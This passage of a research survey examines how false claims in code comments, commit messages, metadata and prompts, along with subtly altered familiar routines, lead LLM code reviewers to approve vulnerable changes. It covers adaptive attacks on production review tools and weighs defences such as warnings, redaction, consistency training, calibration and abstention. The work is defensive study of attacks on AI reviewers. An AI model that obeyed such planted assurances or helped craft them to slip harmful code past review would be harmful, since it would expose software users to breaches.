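Thornton and Cloudflare put the claim in code comments, whereas the controlled tests by Shahriar and colleagues and Alexopoulos and colleagues put it in the reviewing model's prompt. It makes sense for a model to give its prompt more weight, because the prompt normally comes from the people who run the tool, while a comment comes from whoever wrote the code. The prompt tests are therefore a poor guide to what an outside attacker can do.

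But where the claim appears can't be the whole explanation. The forged metadata of Shahriar and colleagues misled models even though it was part of the submission. Liu and Gao also summarise a study, ALIBI, in which false safety claims in comments helped code evade LLM detectors. By contrast, Alexopoulos and colleagues ran 264 tests of fixed false claims in comments and metadata against two production review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. Only one claim gained approval for a change that had not been approved without it, and the tool rejected that change in all five repeats. These tools could search the repository and its history, so they could check a claim against much more than a single function.

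Stronger models do better in some of these studies. Opus 4.5 lost far less than GPT-4o-mini, and Shahriar and colleagues found commercial models less susceptible than open-source ones to all three kinds of claim. In Thornton's tests, though, the weak models resisted about as well as the strong ones. Thornton and Shahriar's group both tested Llama 3.3, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences in model strength can't explain why the two studies got different results for these three.

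For two of the models, GPT 5.2 and Gemini, the results may not conflict. Thornton's misleading comments mostly vouched for the code, for instance by claiming it had already been reviewed. The closest match in the other study is a false report that an earlier analysis had found the code safe. That report left GPT 5.2's detection rate on C and C++ almost unchanged and lowered Gemini's by about 3 points. The description of the task had a much larger effect, which Thornton didn't test for, and its more effective variant lowered the two models' detection rates by 21 and 18 points.

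Llama 3.3 is harder to reconcile with Thornton's results. The same false report lowered its detection rate by 24 points in C and C++ and by 10 in Python. Half of Thornton's programs were in Python. A loss of 10 points is at the edge of the range consistent with his results, and a loss of 24 is well outside it.

Differences in the code may explain some of the remaining gap. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and he confirmed that static analysis could detect every vulnerability. Many of these vulnerabilities were probably of the recognisable kind that Shahriar and colleagues found harder to hide. Alexopoulos and colleagues used files with a median length of 707 lines, and half of the patches changed five lines or fewer. But real code doesn't always produce a large effect. Cloudflare's scripts were also real, and adding 20 comments barely changed the average. A script built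 to steal passwords may also be easier to recognise as harmful than a function with one missing check.

The scoring method probably affects the results more than any of the studies acknowledge. Shahriar et al. and Alexopoulos et al. counted any flag on vulnerable code as a detection. Thornton required a keyword for the right vulnerability, which excludes many flags raised for the wrong reason. On balance, the flags that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 lost under the false assurance were ones raised for the wrong reason. By Thornton's standard, both models would have shown almost no effect in the same test where Sonnet's detection rate fell by 22 points.

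None of the studies varied these factors one at a time. To separate their effects, researchers could put the same claim about the same functions in a comment, a commit message and the prompt in turn, then score each response by its verdict and the flaw it names. They would also need repaired functions to measure false alarms, and repeated runs without the claim to measure random changes.

Both Thornton and Cloudflare tested fixed claims, and Thornton explicitly excluded adaptive attackers, which limits what a defender can conclude from an average effect near zero. With misleading comments added, Thornton's five commercial models missed 14 vulnerabilities they had caught without them, and caught 13 they had missed. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that adaptive attacks did far better than fixed ones against production review tools. The use of fixed claims doesn't explain why Thornton's results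 differ from those of Shahriar and colleagues, who also used fixed claims that weren't tuned to any model.

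## Warnings, removal of context and retraining

A reviewer model can misread a familiar routine or accept a false claim about the code. The easiest response is to warn the model about these errors. An operator can also remove misleading text from the model's input, or retrain the model to make these errors less often.

### Warning the model

Bernstein and colleagues tested a warning as a defense against altered routines. Before every question, they explained the attack, gave an example of a small bug in a familiar routine, and told the model to verify the logic instead of relying on the code's familiar structure. The same three models then predicted the programs' outputs again.

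Average accuracy on altered routines was 16.7% both with and without the warning. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 24.1% to 27.0% with the warning, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.1% to 14.8% and GPT-4o from 8.9% to 8.3%. On unaltered routines, average accuracy rose from 86.3% to 88.8%. By the rough estimate used earlier, the models worked through the routine in about 19% of cases with or without the warning (16.7 / 88.8 with it).

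The researchers tried only one warning, and newer models may respond better. The warning may have failed because it tells the model to check the code without saying which detail to check. In the vowel test, a real check means going through the quoted characters one by one. But a model that has already identified the function can "verify the logic" by restating what a vowel test does, and its answer will still look careful.

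In a related 2025 study, *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, models could choose whether to predict the output of a program or of an altered version. On one set of programs, every model consistently chose the original. When models without extended reasoning did choose the altered version, all except GPT-4o often gave the original's output anyway.

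A correct answer doesn't prove that the model checked the decisive detail. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, found that between 10% and 50% of code models' correct predictions rested on flawed reasoning. An operator testing a warning should therefore also check whether the model's explanation names the decisive detail.

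A warning about metadata gives the model a simpler task, because it can name the text to disregard. Shahriar and colleagues tried two such prompts against their forged metadata. In the general prompt, they told the model to ignore metadata. In the specific one, they listed the places where misleading text could appear and warned that the person submitting the code might have written that text. The table gives the share of correct flags that each model withdrew after seeing the forged metadata.

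| Model | No defence | General prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |

The specific prompt worked well for GPT 5.2 and Gemini. Some of their remaining losses may be random changes of verdict. The open-source models still lost between 39% and 88% of their flags. Claude did worse with either prompt than with none. Its percentages fit 52 lost flags out of 330 without a defence and 81 with the specific prompt. That difference is too large to be chance, and the researchers don't explain it.

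They also didn't report how the prompts affected false alarms. A prompt that says the submitter may be lying could make a model flag more code of every kind, including safe code from honest contributors, and this could account for part of the improvement.

Thornton tested a sceptical prompt that told models to treat all comments as untrusted. With the ordinary prompt, his commercial models stopped detecting 14 vulnerabilities when he added misleading comments. The sceptical prompt reduced this number to 4, and a prompt that made the models list every source of data and trace where the data went reduced it to 10. Thornton thinks this fixed procedure made it harder for the models to notice unexpected flaws. But with the ordinary prompt, the models also began detecting almost as many vulnerabilities as they stopped detecting, so chance may explain much of the difference between prompts.

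Adding a warning costs very little per review, but the results vary so much between models that an operator would have to retest the prompt whenever the model changes.

### Removing the context

Before the reviewer model receives a change, metadata redaction deletes the description and commit message, and comment stripping deletes the comments in the code. In the notation used earlier, the pipeline replaces the contributor's context C with a fixed context C₀, so the verdict is always f(C₀, S) and the contributor's claims can't change it. The prompt still contains the operator's description of the task, which had a large effect in the tests by Shahriar and colleagues, but the operator can word it neutrally.

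Alexopoulos and colleagues tested redaction on two production tools, using 33 changes that each reintroduced a vulnerability the project had already fixed. Adaptive attacks had gotten 32 of them approved. The researchers then removed the text in stages without changing the code. The table shows how many changes each tool still failed to reject.

| What the tool could read besides the code | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
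|---|---|---|
| All of the attacker's text | 17 | 15 |
| Commit message and comments | 5 | 11 |
| Comments only | 1 | 4 |
| Commit message only | 1 | 4 |
| None of the attacker's text | 1 | 3 |
| Neutral text instead | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases, and also removing the commit message and comments restored it in another 12. The tools accepted the remaining four even with neutral text, so persuasive text wasn't the cause. One involved a flaw that affects only a configuration the project advises against. The other three were accepted because of a bug in CodeRabbit's pipeline, and the tool rejected them all once the researchers simulated a fix. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore don't count these four as affected when they say that redaction restored detection in every affected case.

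Partial redaction was less reliable. One change still passed CodeRabbit's review because of its comments alone, and another because of its commit message alone. An operator who removes only the description still lets attackers use comments and commit messages.

Full redaction doesn't guarantee rejection either, because the tools' verdicts on the same change can vary. The researchers reran the review ten times for each of the 29 changes that the tools had rejected when the text was neutral. The tools rejected 25 of them every time and accepted the other four at least once. An attacker who can resubmit freely might therefore get a few changes accepted through repetition alone. The attacks were also designed for tools that read the text. An attacker who knows about the redaction would have to alter the code instead, which this experiment did not test.

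The researchers also did not test redaction on harmless changes, so its effect on false alarms is unknown, but there is good reason to expect an increase. *LAURA* (2025) describes a system for writing review comments. The system gives its model the title and description of each pull request because they help it understand why the code changed. If a contributor deletes a permission check because another part of the program now performs it, the model could learn from the description where to look. Without the description, it sees only that a check has disappeared and may flag the change.

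Metadata can also expose an attacker. Claude Code accepted one harmful change when its metadata was neutral, but rejected it when the metadata claimed to add a protection that the code removed. Redacting the metadata would hide that contradiction from the reviewer.

#### What stripping comments does to detection

Thornton had four commercial models review his programs with misleading comments and with the comments stripped. Without comments, detection fell from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek Chat and from 92.0% to 91.0% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro, but rose from 94.0% to 96.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 91.9% to 95.9% for GPT-5.2. Thornton concludes that stripping harms weaker models because they depend on the context that comments provide.

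The evidence for this is weak. Stripping the comments returns each program to its uncommented form, and DeepSeek also detected 89.0% of the vulnerabilities in that form in the main test. It scored higher with misleading comments because it detected five vulnerabilities it had missed without them and missed one it had detected, a difference that chance could easily produce. The comments were also false, so any help they gave may have come from mentioning the type of flaw.

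The gains for Opus and GPT-5.2 are doubtful as well. The percentages after stripping are consistent with 290 reviews per model, compared with about 100 without the defence. The larger set apparently counts 30 relatively easy programs several times, which would raise the average even if stripping had no effect.

Other evidence points the opposite way for a small model. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), removing comments from ordinary C and C++ functions increased the number of vulnerabilities that Llama 3.1 8B detected from 1,552 to 1,685. The model may have become better at finding flaws or just more likely to flag code. Either way, comments affect verdicts even without an attack. More than half of the functions in that study contained comments, so stripping them changes what the model reads in a large share of ordinary reviews.

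#### A first verdict on the code alone

An operator can keep the metadata and still limit its influence. The reviewer model first judges the code alone, and the pipeline records the verdict. A second review then includes the metadata. If the pipeline flags a change whenever either review does, the final verdict is

final verdict = max(f(C₀, S), f(C, S))

where 1 means vulnerable and 0 means safe. A false assurance can affect the second review but can't remove a flag from the first. A contradiction between the description and the code can still add one.

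Thornton tested this rule with code comments and reports a detection rate of 96.1%, on the same easier mix of programs. The rule doubles the number of model calls and can raise the false-alarm rate, which Thornton didn't measure. For example, if each review wrongly flags 2% of harmless changes, the combined rate is between 2%, when both flag the same changes, and 4%, when they never flag the same one.

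An operator who wants fewer false alarms could use the metadata to clear a flag, but only after the pipeline confirms that the metadata is accurate. In the example of the deleted permission check, the pipeline would have to find the new check before accepting the explanation.

None of these methods can correct a misreading of the code itself. In the main experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the models were given no author's reputation or reassuring description, and they still misread five out of six altered routines. After redaction, the model still sees the same code with the same missing detail. If f(C₀, S) is wrong, holding the context at C₀ only makes the model repeat the error.

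### Retraining the model

If models misread familiar routines because they have seen so many copies, one possible remedy is to remove copies from the training data. Developers already do this, a process called deduplication, mainly to avoid wasting computing power. The simplest method removes files that are exactly the same. A more thorough one splits each file into overlapping runs of a few tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, and compares the sets of runs:

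overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two files is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. The program groups files whose estimated overlap passes a threshold, such as 0.7, and keeps one file from each group.

Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured exact matching and similarity matching on the histories of 306 public code repositories. A typical history contained the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code, because each edit leaves most of a file unchanged. Exact matching removed none of these copies, while similarity matching reduced them to about two.

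Versions of the same file are an easy case, however, because they share most of their text. If two programmers write a vowel test with different names, a different layout and a loop instead of a list, their versions may share almost no text, and similarity matching would keep both. But it would group a file containing the correct vowel test with an otherwise identical file that lacks the lower-case u, and discard one. It can therefore remove the contrast that might teach a model to read the list, while leaving the repetition that makes the routine familiar.

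*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that repeated function matters more here than repeated text. It examined Python code generated by the model OLMo-3-32B that did the same thing as code in the training data without copying its wording. On average, the training data contained 83 near-duplicates of such code in meaning, but fewer than one in wording. The comparison group averaged about 14 near-duplicates in meaning. The study looked at writing code, so it doesn't show that the same repetition causes errors in review.

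A program that finds duplicates in meaning would have to recognise when two different-looking routines do the same thing, and when a routine that looks right does something else. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the models lack this ability. They also argue that routines such as vowel tests are too central to programming to remove, and cite earlier research in which removing such patterns made models generalise worse and did little to reduce the bias.

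#### Training on difficult examples

Developers can instead add training examples that a model will misjudge if it reads the code superficially. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes this as the main defence against transformed code. It warns that poorly balanced examples can make a model worse on ordinary code or leave it vulnerable to new kinds of attack.

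No known study has trained a reviewer model on altered familiar routines and then tested it on routines it had not seen. The closest evidence comes from training on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, which often differ in only a small detail. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), models trained without explicit reasoning tended to learn what vulnerable code looks like and kept flagging it after the repair. Training with written reasoning reduced the share of harmless functions that Llama 3.1 8B flagged from 94.38% to 64.60%, which is still far too high for a screening pipeline.

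The models trained with reasoning also held up better when the researchers altered the test code. But those alterations weren't designed to exploit confidence in a familiar routine, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle the vowel test.

*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found little correlation between a model's accuracy on ordinary code and its robustness to attack. Under attack, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by about 4% on average, compared with 19% for Gemini. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to test both accuracy and robustness, and the robustness test should include routines that were not used in training.

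#### Training the model to ignore claims

Consistency training addresses misleading context more directly. Developers show the model the same question with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's suggested answer, and train it to respond the same way both times. In code screening, this would train the model towards the condition f(C₁, S) = f(C₂, S).

Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, report that two versions of consistency training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues. One version trained the model to produce the same outputs with and without the cues, and the other trained it to have the same internal activations. Both used the model's own responses as training targets, which avoids teaching it outdated answers from an older dataset.

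Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether the gains carry over to other cues. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four versions of the method. The training data contained 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer.

All four versions made the models follow that kind of cue less often. When the cue came first, as in training, each version removed at least 80% of the cases in which a wrong suggestion misled the model. When the cue came after the answer options, the two versions that match internal processing removed only 14% to 28%. The gains were also smaller for five kinds of cue absent from training, and on Llama, the version that matches outputs barely helped with those.

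The models didn't learn to tell good suggestions from bad ones, since correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues also found that the parts of the model that carry a cue to the answer were still in use. Resetting those parts corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, so the training weakened the cue's effect but didn't remove the mechanism behind it.

Without a cue, retraining lowered the models' accuracy by at most five percentage points on the main test, although one version also reduced Gemma's accuracy on a second test. For code screening, losing the influence of correct suggestions could matter more. A reviewer model should disregard a contributor's claim that a scanner found nothing, but it should use a real scan result from the pipeline, which is reliable evidence it would miss if trained to ignore both.

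These were general knowledge and reasoning questions, and no comparable test covers code review. The results still suggest that training examples for code review would need claims in descriptions, commit messages and comments, both before and after the code, and that the test would need kinds of claim that the training left out. A company that uses a commercial model through an API may have to depend on the provider for this training.

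Consistency training also preserves the model's existing mistakes. The version that matches outputs trains the model to answer as it would without the cue. If a reviewer model accepts an altered routine when it reads the code alone, this training teaches it to accept the routine regardless of the metadata.

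## Uncertainty calibration and abstention

A pipeline can also leave the reviewer model unchanged and accept its verdict only when the model's confidence is high enough. Otherwise the pipeline abstains, meaning it withholds the verdict and passes the change to another check. This depends on calibration, the agreement between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For a calibrated reviewer, about 80% of the verdicts given at 80% confidence are correct.

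### Where the confidence comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the model has to answer "safe" or "vulnerable", the pipeline can read the probability of each word, provided the supplier exposes it. When a model reasons in writing first, that reasoning usually determines the answer, so the final word can get a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was weak.

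The pipeline can instead ask the model how likely its verdict is to be right, which works with any model. Or it can run the same model several times on the same code, with some randomness in word choice, and use the share of runs that agree as its confidence score.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts n verdicts into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

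ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of verdicts in bin m. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, while one that is always certain but right only 20% of the time scores 0.8.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) compared several sources of confidence. Three models wrote 36,000 Python programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks and estimated how likely each program was to be secure. The researchers then tested the programs. All three models were overconfident, and their stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Token probabilities had a much higher ECE, about 0.80, but they measured how predictable the program's text was, not the probability of a verdict.

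These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers asked the models for the probability that a program was secure assuming it worked, but counted every program that didn't work as insecure. The models were also judging their own code rather than someone else's. Repeated runs had an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero only because the researchers set the confidence to the share of 20 programs that passed the tests, and a screening pipeline wouldn't have those test results.

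Confidence scores can also be useless despite a low ECE. When GPT-4o-mini listed possible vulnerabilities before stating its confidence, its ECE fell to about 0.07 at the highest randomness settings. At the top setting, 12.2% of its programs were secure, and its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.12. Stating 12.2% for every program would have scored slightly better, at 0.107, without distinguishing secure programs from insecure ones.

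### Choosing when to abstain

Suppose the pipeline accepts every verdict whose confidence is at least t. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = accepted verdicts / all verdicts

selective risk = wrong accepted verdicts / accepted verdicts

Raising t lowers coverage. It lowers risk only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes one way to set the threshold t, which is to minimise the number of correct answers withheld plus the number of wrong answers accepted on labelled examples. This treats the two mistakes as equally bad. In code screening, withholding a correct verdict adds some review time, while accepting a harmful change can cause a breach. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) recommend setting a limit on risk, then choosing the threshold that gives the most coverage within it. For security, they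 suggest measuring how often the model labels vulnerable code as safe.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for the attacker's inputs

Suppose an LLM reviewer clears 900 code changes at 95% confidence and 45 of them are harmful. It is right about the other 855, or 95%, so it is calibrated on average. If an attacker then submits only changes like those 45, the reviewer clears each one at 95% confidence and is wrong every time. The reviewer hasn't changed, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on these inputs is 0.95.

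If a share q of the changes cleared at this confidence comes from the attacker, and the rest are like the original 900, the reviewer's accuracy on them is

(1 − q) × 0.95

If an attacker submits 1% of the code changes and all of them get through, accuracy falls from 95% to 94.05%. An operator who monitors calibration would hardly notice the drop.

Calibration holds for a particular distribution, or mix, of inputs, so it may not hold for the inputs an attacker chooses. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), where they note that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it.

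### Temperature scaling keeps the queue in order

Developers can recalibrate a model without retraining it. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw scores by a single positive number T, which they fit on labelled examples. With two possible verdicts, only the difference z between their raw scores matters. The confidence in the preferred verdict becomes

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|/T))

Scaling with a T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. Scaling with any positive T keeps verdicts in the same order of confidence, because c rises with |z|/T, and if |z₁| is larger than |z₂|, then |z₁|/T is larger than |z₂|/T.

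Suppose the reviewer clears a harmful change at 95% confidence and a harmless one at 70%. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers these figures to 81% and 60%. If the pipeline checks the least confident verdicts first, the harmless change still comes first, and a team that can check 100 changes a day would check the same 100 as before scaling. With a fixed threshold of 85%, the pipeline would now withhold the harmful change, but also every change the model was less sure about.

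With three or more possible labels, temperature scaling can change how verdicts rank by confidence, because the scores of the other labels also affect the result. Two other common methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, usually preserve the ranking. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can map many different scores to the same value. Rathnasuriya and Yang warn that if the threshold falls on such a value, arbitrary tie-breaking decides which verdicts the pipeline accepts.

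### Confident errors in code models

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested whether calibration helps code models abstain on the right cases. They trained seven models (CodeBERT, RoBERTa, GraphCodeBERT, StarCoder-3B, CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) on two tasks. They compared 13 uncertainty measures before and after applying temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

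| | Vulnerability detection | Defect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 27,318 C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU | 33,822 C and C++ functions from CodeChef |
| Labels | Vulnerable, clean | No defect, wrong output, timeout, runtime error |
| Accuracy of the seven models | 59.6–64.3% | 76.2–85.4% |
| Highest ECE before calibration | 48.65% | 72.13% |
| AUARC of many measures before calibration | 0.681–0.754 | 0.885–0.927 |

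AUARC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The evaluator withholds predictions one at a time, starting with the least confident, measures the accuracy of the remaining predictions at each step, and averages the results. Withholding predictions at random would give an AUARC about equal to the model's ordinary accuracy.

CodeBERT's accuracy on vulnerabilities was 63.3%, and its area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) was about 0.754 with several of the measures. Perfect ordering, which withholds every wrong prediction first, would give about 0.92, so CodeBERT achieved roughly two fifths of the possible improvement over random ordering. For one of these measures, isotonic regression cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.9% to 2.2%, but AUARC stayed near 0.754, so at the same coverage the pipeline would still accept largely the same wrong predictions.

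Calibration can give an uncertainty measure a very low expected calibration error (ECE) even when the measure barely separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, by assigning nearly every prediction the model's average accuracy. Mutual information is the clearest example. On defect prediction, isotonic regression reduced its ECE for CodeBERT from 72.13% to 0.10%. Yet its area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) was only 0.772 to 0.843 across the models, close to their ordinary accuracy, which means it ordered predictions little better than chance.

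Temperature scaling made CodeBERT's highest-probability confidence worse, raising its expected calibration error on vulnerabilities from 14.6% to 20.3%. But the researchers divided the final confidence score by the temperature instead of dividing the raw scores, so this result may not apply to the standard method.

The study used models of at most 7 billion parameters, trained to choose a label. They were weak detectors on the vulnerability data, where always choosing the more common label would be right about 54% of the time. Larger reviewer models may be better at giving their wrong answers lower confidence than their right ones. The test also had no attacker, so it shows that confident errors remain after calibration on ordinary code, but not how many an attacker could cause.

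*When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), a short position paper by the same researchers, compares 16 uncertainty measures across vulnerability detection, defect prediction and code generation. It reports that many measures tracked correctness to some degree, but few were reliable for deciding when to abstain, and none worked best on every task. The paper gives no figures for the individual measures, so these findings are hard to check. Its calibration results cover DeepSeek-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B on code generation, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B and Qwen-Coder-7B on defect prediction.

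### Repeated runs of one model

Comparing a model's answers across runs can expose a guess, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes on trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compared each model's main answer with 15 further samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

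Error detection was measured with AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher error score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. Disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow almost from the definition, since self-consistent errors show no disagreement. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors. Token probabilities scored 0.46 to 0.63, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75.

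In the Qwen and Llama families, the number of self-consistent errors stayed stable or rose slightly as the models grew, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. The errors that remain in a stronger model could therefore be harder to find by running it again.

Bernstein and colleagues' results on altered routines suggest the same problem in code. GPT-4o predicted 8.9% of outputs correctly over ten runs of each combination of program and routine. A correct majority requires at least six correct runs out of ten, so at most 15% of combinations can have reached it (8.9% / 60%). A majority vote would therefore have left most of the errors uncorrected.

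### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible verdicts instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right verdict. The operator starts with labelled past cases and computes for each one

s = 1 − p(correct verdict)

where p is the probability the model gave to the verdict that turned out to be correct. For a 90% guarantee, the operator finds the threshold τ that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new change, the set includes every verdict with a probability of at least 1 − τ. If τ is 0.7, as an illustration, a change that the model considers 95% likely to be safe gets the set {safe}, and the pipeline clears it. A change at 60% gets {safe, vulnerable}, and the pipeline abstains.

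The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but it assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. It also holds only on average over all cases. If one change in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer that calls everything safe has the right verdict in its set 99% of the time while missing every harmful one. To avoid this, an operator can calibrate harmful and harmless changes separately, which requires enough labelled examples of harmful changes.

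Malware researchers use related methods to withhold verdicts on unfamiliar programs. *Transcend* and *Transcendent*, cited in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), reject low-confidence verdicts as malware changes over time. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) describes a version that calculates the share of past examples at least as unusual as the new program and rejects the verdict if that share is too small. This helps when new malware looks unusual to the model, but an input that exploits the model's confidence looks familiar, so it may pass.

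Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured what happens when misleading context changes a model's probabilities after calibration. They tested four open models on multiple-choice questions, not code. Coverage, the share of questions for which the prediction set contained the right answer, fell from the guaranteed 90% to 74%. For a predictor that combined the four models, it fell from 87% to 47% on the group of questions an attacker would be most likely to target. When the misleading context affected only a chosen tenth of the questions, coverage fell from 92.2% to 51.9% on that tenth, but only from 90.1% to 86.0% overall.

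Abstention still stopped many of the errors. When misleading context turned the combined predictor's right answer into a wrong one, the system acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. The figure for Qwen2.5-32B alone was 71.4%, even though it was the most confident of the tested models before the context was added.

Recalibrating on questions with misleading context restored overall coverage to 90%. The system did this by returning larger sets, so it answered only 3.6% of the questions without human help. Under the original calibration, it had answered 9.2% on its own with misleading context and 44.6% without it. Recalibrating would also require the operator to know in advance what kind of misleading context to expect.

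The 90% coverage guarantee still holds for honest developers' changes, as long as they remain exchangeable with the calibration cases and the attacker can't alter them or their context. If attacks make up a share q of all changes, overall coverage is still at least (1 − q) × 90%, but coverage for the attacker's own changes can be zero.

### Methods built for adversarial inputs

Robust conformal prediction tries to keep the coverage guarantee under attack. The operator specifies which modifications an attacker could make to an input. The method then bounds how far any of them could move the model's score and enlarges the prediction sets to allow for it. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) defines robust coverage in this way. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also gives a method that leaves the ordinary sets unchanged and calculates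 how much coverage an attack of a given size could remove. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead simulate attacks during calibration. When the simulated attacks had a suitable strength, coverage stayed close to the target over a range of actual attack strengths.

Robust methods assume that the correct verdict stays the same across the permitted set of inputs, so they suit false claims better than altered routines. A false claim leaves the correct verdict unchanged, but bounding the effect of every possible text is difficult, and removing the text is simpler. With an altered routine, the small modification changes the correct verdict, as it does when the vowel test is missing the lower-case u.

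Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about the size of the modification. Their algorithm first trains a classifier h on labelled data. It then searches for another rule that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in a new, unlabelled batch. It abstains on the inputs where the two disagree. An attacker who repeats one error many times creates a suspicious cluster, which a system that checks each input separately can't detect.

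The algorithm guarantees, with high probability, that

share of ordinary inputs rejected + share of new inputs misclassified ≤ ε

where ε shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). Here n is the number of examples, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted rules are. Ignoring other factors, d = 10 and n = 10,000 would make ε about 3%, which allows some 300 wrong verdicts in 10,000 changes. A modern language model is far more flexible than that, and an attacker may need only one wrong verdict. The experiments that support the method are also simple tests on handwritten letters.

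Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study inputs that arrive one at a time, as code changes do, in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. An attacker can insert any number of inputs, and the system can abstain on those without penalty. The researchers count wrong verdicts plus abstentions on ordinary inputs. They prove that after T inputs this total grows at most in proportion to d² log T, where d is the VC dimension of the class of possible classifiers, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

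The result is strong, but its main version assumes that the system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and learns the correct label after each one. Goel and colleagues say it can be adapted to work with fewer labels. In code screening, a missed harmful change may stay undiscovered for months, so the system would keep learning from an incomplete record.

Developers can also train a model directly to abstain. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a classifier and its rejection rule together on adversarial inputs. This addresses a gap in ordinary adversarial training, which does not explicitly enforce calibration on modified inputs, according to *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Attackers can also target the confidence figure. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that most defences it tested against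 such attacks were ineffective or made matters worse.

### The best case for calibration

Most errors in code screening are ordinary mistakes, and confidence can help find them. CodeBERT's confidence ranking was far from perfect but clearly better than random. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every combination of model and dataset. A pipeline with time to check only some of its verdicts would do better to start with the least confident ones than to choose at random, as long as no attacker is exploiting that rule.

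A method trained to recognise confident errors could do more than a confidence score alone, because it can use information the score leaves out. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers (probes) on a model's internal activations. On self-consistent errors, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.75–0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69–0.79 when tested on a different one. Adding activations from a second model raised these ranges to 0.81–0.93 and 0.79–0.88.

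An operator usually can't read a commercial model's activations, but a probe can work without them. In one test with answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe that used only a second model's activations scored 0.874, compared with 0.825 for one that used Qwen's own. An operator could therefore run an open model alongside a commercial reviewer and train the probe on the open model's activations.

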